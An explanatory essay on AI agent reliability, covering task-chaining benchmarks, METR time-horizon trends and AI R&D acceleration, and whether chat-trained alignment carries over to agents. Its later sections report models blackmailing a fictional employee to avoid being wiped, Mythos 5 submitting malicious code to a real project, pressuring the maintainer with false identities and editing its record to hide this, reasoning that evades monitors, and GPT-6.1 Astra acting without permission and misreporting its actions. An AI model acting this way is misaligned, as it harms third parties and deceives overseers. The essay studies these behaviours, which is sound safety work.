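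The most direct test of independence comes from the software company Postman. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models small jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading. They then joined up to 20 of these jobs into a chain. If failures were independent, multiplying the success rates of the separate jobs should have predicted the success rate of the chain. For chains of two, it did. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, and the models achieved 74.4%. (These figures leave out two services whose 20-part chains no model completed.)

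Some of this gap comes from the grading, which checked only the end of the chain and the earlier steps that mattered for it. But Wan and colleagues also think that a model that completes the early jobs on a service tends to complete the later ones, so failures cluster. Clustering makes long jobs easier to finish. If 1% of steps go wrong at random, only 37% of 100-step jobs are free of errors, compared with about 90% if the same number of errors come in bursts of ten.

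Long jobs are therefore harder for real agents than the simple formula predicts when one error leads to others. When errors cluster in a few jobs, the other jobs are easier than predicted. The formula explains why small gains in reliability matter so much, but it can't predict the longest job a particular agent will finish.

### A million steps without an error

A harness can also raise reliability without changing the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred.

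Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so old mistakes could not build up in the context. They repeated the request for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

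If the model makes one error in 1,000, it has almost no chance of completing the whole puzzle without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no separate reasoning before it answers. The system made every move correctly.

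Voting works only if the model doesn't keep giving the same wrong answer. The software therefore discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their addition task, so it doesn't work well for every task.

The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, and software could compare the answers exactly because each move had one correct form. In the invoice job, nobody knew the steps in advance, and two good programs for finding the error could look quite different. The experiment shows how far a harness can extend a model when the work divides neatly, but most of the work people want agents to do doesn't divide that way.

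### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden improvements before agents became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from Anderson's *More Is Different*, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities from smaller models' results.

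In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps could be a mirage. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their claim that emergent abilities appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric". Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. Across five models of increasing size, accuracy on each digit rises by ten percentage points from one model to the next.

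| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 0.5% |
| B | 69% | 2% |
| C | 79% | 9% |
| D | 89% | 31% |
| E | 99% | 90% |

The last column is pⁿ again, with n fixed at ten. Someone who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that models A and B couldn't do arithmetic and that model E had suddenly learned it.

Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. On six of their tasks, a continuous measure of the models' predictions was already improving while the scores were still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

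Later work supports part of each side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues that found some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error in its first stage of training falls below a certain point, even when the abilities are measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. A jump in a pass-or-fail score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, though sudden changes do happen. This matters because many agent tests give no credit for an unfinished job.

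An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one for the person using the system. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so model E is useful in a way that model C is not, even if the improvement from C to E was gradual.

### When a small gain changes a decision

A gradual gain in reliability can also change whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person T hours by hand, and checking an agent's work takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person has to do the task by hand and spend another d hours clearing up the damage. With a success rate of s, delegating takes the person c + (1 − s)(T + d) hours on average. Delegating therefore saves time on average when s is greater than (c + d) / (T + d).

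Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking the agent's work takes one hour, and a failure does four hours of damage. Delegating then saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 62.5% of the time. At 60% success, delegating takes 4.2 hours on average, so the person should do the work, but at 65% it takes 3.8 hours, so the agent should do it.

A tiny improvement in the model can be enough to change the decision. If a task has 100 steps and any unrepaired error is fatal, a success rate of 99.5% per step gives 61% for the whole task, just below the threshold. A rate of 99.6%, or one fewer fatal error in every 1,000 steps, gives 67%, which is above it.

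The threshold also depends on things outside the model. If a failure takes 40 hours to repair instead of four, the agent has to succeed 93% of the time. If checking takes as long as doing the task, delegating never saves time, however good the agent is. Permissions that limit the damage and tests that speed up checking can therefore make an agent worth using without making it more capable.

The rule optimistically assumes that checking catches every failure. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident even as they missed defects that produced no visible error. Each missed defect makes a failure more damaging and raises the threshold.

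Applying the rule also requires the success rate for a single attempt, which test results may not show. When Wan and colleagues ran each task five times, the 19 models each succeeded at least once on 85% to 92% of tasks, but the share on which they succeeded all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

Tasks differ in how long they take, how easy they are to check and how much damage a failure does, so their thresholds for delegation differ. As models steadily improve, people will probably start delegating some tasks long before others. Total use would jump only if many tasks had similar thresholds, or if a new harness or permission lowered many thresholds at once.

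## Do the measurements show a jump or a steady climb?

Small gains in reliability can let a model finish much longer tasks, so the length of those tasks is a useful measure of progress. METR has published such measurements since March 2025, and they show exponential growth that has been faster since about 2024. Internal data from Anthropic suggest that progress sped up again from late 2025, but the company has kept most of the best evidence private. The way people use agents has also changed, but more smoothly.

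### From human timings to a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do its tasks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were testing the task.

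METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. The curve gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

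p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fit an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1. The curve then gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

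METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling covers the same distance, and fits a straight line to find the trend. It repeats the calculation many times with random samples of its tasks and runs to estimate the range of error.

### The results so far

The table shows three stages of METR's work: *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025); Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026 with more tasks; and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

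| Results | Doubling time | Longest time horizon of a public model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months since 2019 | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| January 2026 | 131 days since 2023 (range 107 to 161), or 89 days since 2024 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Opus 4.5; range 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes) |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

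A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of a little over three each year. One that doubles every 131 days grows by a factor of seven, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of ten.

Part of the change in January came from the tasks. METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (129 to 211) with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, although the two sets of models were nearly the same. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

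METR's public results show neither a clear further acceleration nor a slowdown during 2026. The November doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January results, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets. In November, growth was still tenfold a year, the rate given in the post.

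A single result can easily change people's impression of the trend. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

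### How large is a jump?

One way to measure a jump is to calculate how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the doubling time is D and the record rises from H₁ to H₂, that time is D × log₂(H₂/H₁). For example, if the record doubles every seven months, a model that quadruples it makes two doublings, or 14 months of progress. If that model appears two months after the previous record holder, the trend accounts for two of those months and the other 12 are the jump.

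By this measure, how surprising Opus 4.6 is depends on which earlier trend we compare it with. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and multiplied the record by about 2.25. That is 8 months of progress on the seven-month trend, 5 months on the 131-day trend and less than 3.5 months on the 89-day trend. The error ranges matter even more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The low end would mean no progress over the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean more than two years of progress on the seven-month trend.

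The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection to measuring jumps. It argues that a test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, because a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Measuring progress in months avoids some of this problem, since nobody has to decide how much ability a point represents. But a new record is higher than every earlier score, so converting it to months still assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line.

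A one-off jump and a lasting change in the growth rate can look alike for some time. Suppose the record is one hour and has been doubling every seven months. In one scenario, a new model quadruples the record and progress then continues at the old rate. In the other, the doubling time falls to three and a half months, with no sudden gain.

| Months later | Old trend | One-off quadrupling | Doubling time halved |
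|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |

Both scenarios give 16 hours after 14 months, so the latest record alone would not show which one had happened. Results from models released during those months, or later, would show the difference. After a one-off jump, new models follow a line parallel to the old one, whereas after a change of slope they keep moving further away from it.

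### One step at Claude Mythos, or a steeper slope?

This problem became practical in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence came mainly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and from Anthropic's own version of it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Mythos represented over eight months of progress in two months. Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it had identified came from human research and not from AI assistance.

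A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gave a reason to expect only a single jump. If Mythos was a larger size of model than Anthropic had offered before, introducing that size would produce a gain that the company could not repeat with every release. Opus 4.7, a later model in the smaller Opus series, had continued along the earlier trend, which is consistent with this explanation.

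From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study models that the public had not seen, examine internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and interview about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the underlying pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At those rates, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months to three years did before.

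The assessment included three recent, unreleased Anthropic models, which the company finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the three added models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out the single step. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) With only the public models, he writes, one could still believe that Mythos was a step and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

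The unreleased models add little evidence on whether progress jumped once or has been faster ever since October 2025. As a rough calculation, eight months of progress in two is a gain of six months over the old trend. If that was a single step, models from July and October should both be about six months ahead of the old trend. If progress has instead been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the lead grows by 0.9 months every month, so it should be about eight months in July and eleven in October. The two accounts differ by only two months of progress in July and five in October, and three models from one company, all trained within a few months of each other, are not much evidence for deciding between them.

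METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of the findings but said that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster." He also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

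Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports a concern that METR cannot properly check a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models. It has still reached conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

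The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

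Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A change in who leads can make an industry appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how this happened with revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, total revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, without either company speeding up.

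The public evidence is stronger for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so companies can train models on the results. The fourth, which tested models without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison.

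The evidence for a steeper slope at Anthropic is therefore suggestive, and stronger than the evidence for a single step, but METR's most important reasons are not public. A steeper slope would mean that models are improving faster. That alone would not make them a different kind of system, although it could make new uses possible sooner than people expect.

### How far can the time horizon be trusted?

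Many critics accept METR's arithmetic but doubt that its tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the two that METR itself had described. Software scores the tasks, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents and seldom has to ration a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

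METR agrees with much of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's daily work. The people it timed were new to each task, so they were more like freelancers in their first week than employees who know the project. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a separate study of SWE-bench Verified, it found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

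But METR argues that its measured growth rate can be right even if the time horizons themselves are wrong. It found similar growth on messier subsets of its tasks, and a shorter doubling time, under three months, on SWE-bench Verified. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found exponential growth there too, although the horizons differed widely between fields and much of the data was less reliable. METR also calculated that if every time horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon only about two years later than predicted, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings of seven months each.

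That reply works only if the error is the same for old and new models. Naam argues that it isn't, because the gap between tests and real work is growing. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from test scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

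OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can draw METR's type of curve through these results. The task length at which agents succeed half the time then rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

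This calculation is rough, and its figures for 80% success are far shorter than any task in it. Researchers may also have given agents harder jobs as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, it shows how Naam and METR could both be right. Agents may be getting much better at long jobs that they still often fail, while the length of the jobs they can do dependably grows slowly. On METR's own tasks, however, the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar.

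The human timings are another weak point. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Witkin adds that the people it did time were a small and biased sample. Errors in the times for long tasks would change the trend's slope as well as its level, because those tasks mainly affect the results of recent models. If METR's times for these tasks were all double the true values, the latest models' time horizons could appear up to twice as long as they should, while those of older models stayed the same.

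More timings would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, a forum post, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting failed attempts or the cost of inventing the tasks.

The tasks can also become too easy. If a model completes nearly all of them, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate begins to fall as tasks get longer, and a horizon of 15 hours can fit the data almost as well as one of 60. This is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview arrived just as this happened, so the time horizon gave only an imprecise estimate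 of the jump people most wanted to measure.

METR responded to saturation with harder tasks in November, and it added some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who views AI as normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can therefore still fail to judge which tasks are worth doing.

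### How much freedom do people give their agents?

A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, but users may let it do much less. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the main public evidence on how much they allow. The longest one in a thousand turns grew smoothly over three months, to more than 45 minutes. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, about one-sixtieth as long.

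A sudden jump in a model's capability could still produce a gradual rise in use. People need time to discover what a new model can do, and they may not use it more until they trust it. They also start using it more in different weeks, which spreads the increase over time.

Experienced users turned approvals off more often, but they also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as a person interrupted it.

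Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Opus 4.5's time horizon of more than five hours can't be compared directly with the longest turns, which lasted about 45 minutes, because the horizon is in human working time and the turns are in machine time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn does 3 hours 45 minutes of human work, which is not far short of the horizon. A 45-second turn does less than four minutes' worth. Most of the gap is therefore in everyday use.

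Some of that gap is probably sensible. People who need dependable results have good reason to give an agent tasks much shorter than its time horizon. Many jobs, such as renaming a variable, are also too small to need five hours of autonomy.

Later figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers have early access to its models and good reasons to try them. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, an increase of 105%. In two separate questions, OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff.

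The gap between heavy users and the median widened. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent about 7.6 times as much as the median in September and 9.6 times as much in October. But higher spending does not necessarily mean more autonomy. A researcher who runs fifty agents on short jobs and reads every result could spend as much as one who leaves a single large job running overnight.

The success rates suggest that people still have good reason to stay involved. Agents working alone succeeded on 79% of OpenAI's tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff at Anthropic similarly told METR in the autumn of 2026 that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

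## Does good behaviour in conversation carry over to action?

A time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a job, but not how it treats other people while doing it. Developers train models to be honest and refuse harmful requests, and for a long time they did most of this training in conversations. If an agent is only a better assistant, that training should still work when the model has tools. If it doesn't, a company can't assume that a model that behaves well as a chatbot will behave well as an agent.

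One failure by an agent would not show that agents are a new kind of system, since chatbots are inconsistent too. A chatbot may refuse a request and then grant it when the user presents it as part of a story. To support that conclusion, the failures should occur mainly when a model acts, and they should persist after ordinary improvements to its training.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is going to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each contains a tempting way to misbehave.

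*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause in its Claude 4 models. The vast majority of those models' safety training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people used Claude mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues think the honeypots fell outside this training, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The good habits that chat training gives the Assistant character seem to weaken when the model writes for a different character.

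They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, or whether the model had picked it up from training on other work. They rejected both explanations, partly because behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effects of long training on tasks, where the reward depends on the result.

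### Which training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write scenarios that resembled the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction that encouraged the AI to think about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

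Their most efficient examples contained no agents. In these, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asked Claude for advice, so Claude only had to discuss the user's dilemma.

| Examples added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
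| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

But the advice had to be good. As a last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Training on conversations therefore improved Claude's actions when the conversations contained careful reasons. Training on examples of correct action without such reasons barely helped, even in tests that closely resembled the examples.

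The model trained on advice also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic had used the honeypot method on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The method brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Someone who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

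Training on documents also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The same information was less effective when they rewrote it as questions and answers in a chat, perhaps because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents.

Another experiment started with existing safety training, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added lists of tools and more varied background instructions to the prompts. The tools were useless for the request, and a person was present in every conversation. Behaviour in the honeypots still improved faster than with the plain version. Part of the gap between chat and action may therefore be superficial. The model had learned to be careful in prompts that looked like chat, and adding a list of tools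 was enough to stop a prompt from looking like chat.

These results are evidence against a strict divide between talking and acting, but they come from a narrow set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The bad option in the honeypots, such as blackmail, is also unusually easy to recognise, whereas a harmful step in a long technical job can look like progress.

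### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such a case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also happened in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but in none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

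In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* contrasts this conduct with Claude's constitution, under which Claude should "basically never" lie or actively deceive.

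AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous work. It had also not told them to leave strangers alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models trained for alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects its limits. The testers had relied on good behaviour carrying over from conversation to action. Switching off the filters left the alignment training in place, because the two are separate. The incident is therefore informative about what that training achieved alone, but much less so about a released product with its protections on.

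In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions so that the challenge seemed to have no solution within its limits, which partly excuses the agents' behaviour. But in other runs, the agent went beyond the limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Asking the model and watching it act

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its error would be factual, and its values might be sound. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the worst run.

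The researchers took the record up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and compacted it into a summary, as the harness would in any long job. They edited the summary in up to 16 places to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue the job for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

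With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the job, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Telling the model not to attack therefore had much more effect than telling it who would suffer. This is somewhat encouraging for people who write instructions for agents, but they can't list every bad action in advance.

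Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven compared, that often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. The six included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

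One possible explanation is that alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult jobs than to direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, since that would require detailed knowledge of the training. Another, simpler reason may be that a model asked about harm is prompted to consider it, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to think of it unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

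The replays also began with an attack already under way. Sinha and colleagues found that models tend to make more mistakes after reading a record full of their own, and a summary of a half-finished attack could have a similar effect. The replays therefore don't show how often these models would have begun such an attack from scratch. Models can also differ widely. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

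Mythos 5's reasons make an honest mistake less likely. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and point out that it can defeat software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, because the reasoning contains an excuse.

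Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack in any of these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it more often recognises that its alignment might be under test. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model more likely to attack, if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, or less likely, if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct. Järviniemi's team excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it too often recognised that the setting was simulated.

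### Persistence and permission

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back in late September after a related problem appeared in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had not met the company's standard in these areas. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the release as scrapped, while TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) calls it a delay.

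The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become better at finishing difficult work. It stopped less often before a task was complete, a behaviour OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain described a tension between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permitted scope.

Suppose an agent writing a report needs a figure from a folder it can't open. It could stop and ask, or it could look for another copy in a colleague's files. A test that gives credit only for the finished report favours searching the colleague's files, and so does training that rewards the result, unless the developer also checks how the agent obtained the figure. In chat, the same persistence usually leads only to a longer or more thorough answer.

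This makes it doubtful that more capable models will automatically behave better as agents. The evidence from successive models is mixed. Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, but Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. GPT-6.1 Astra completed more complex tasks but was worse at keeping to users' limits.

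### Failures that need action

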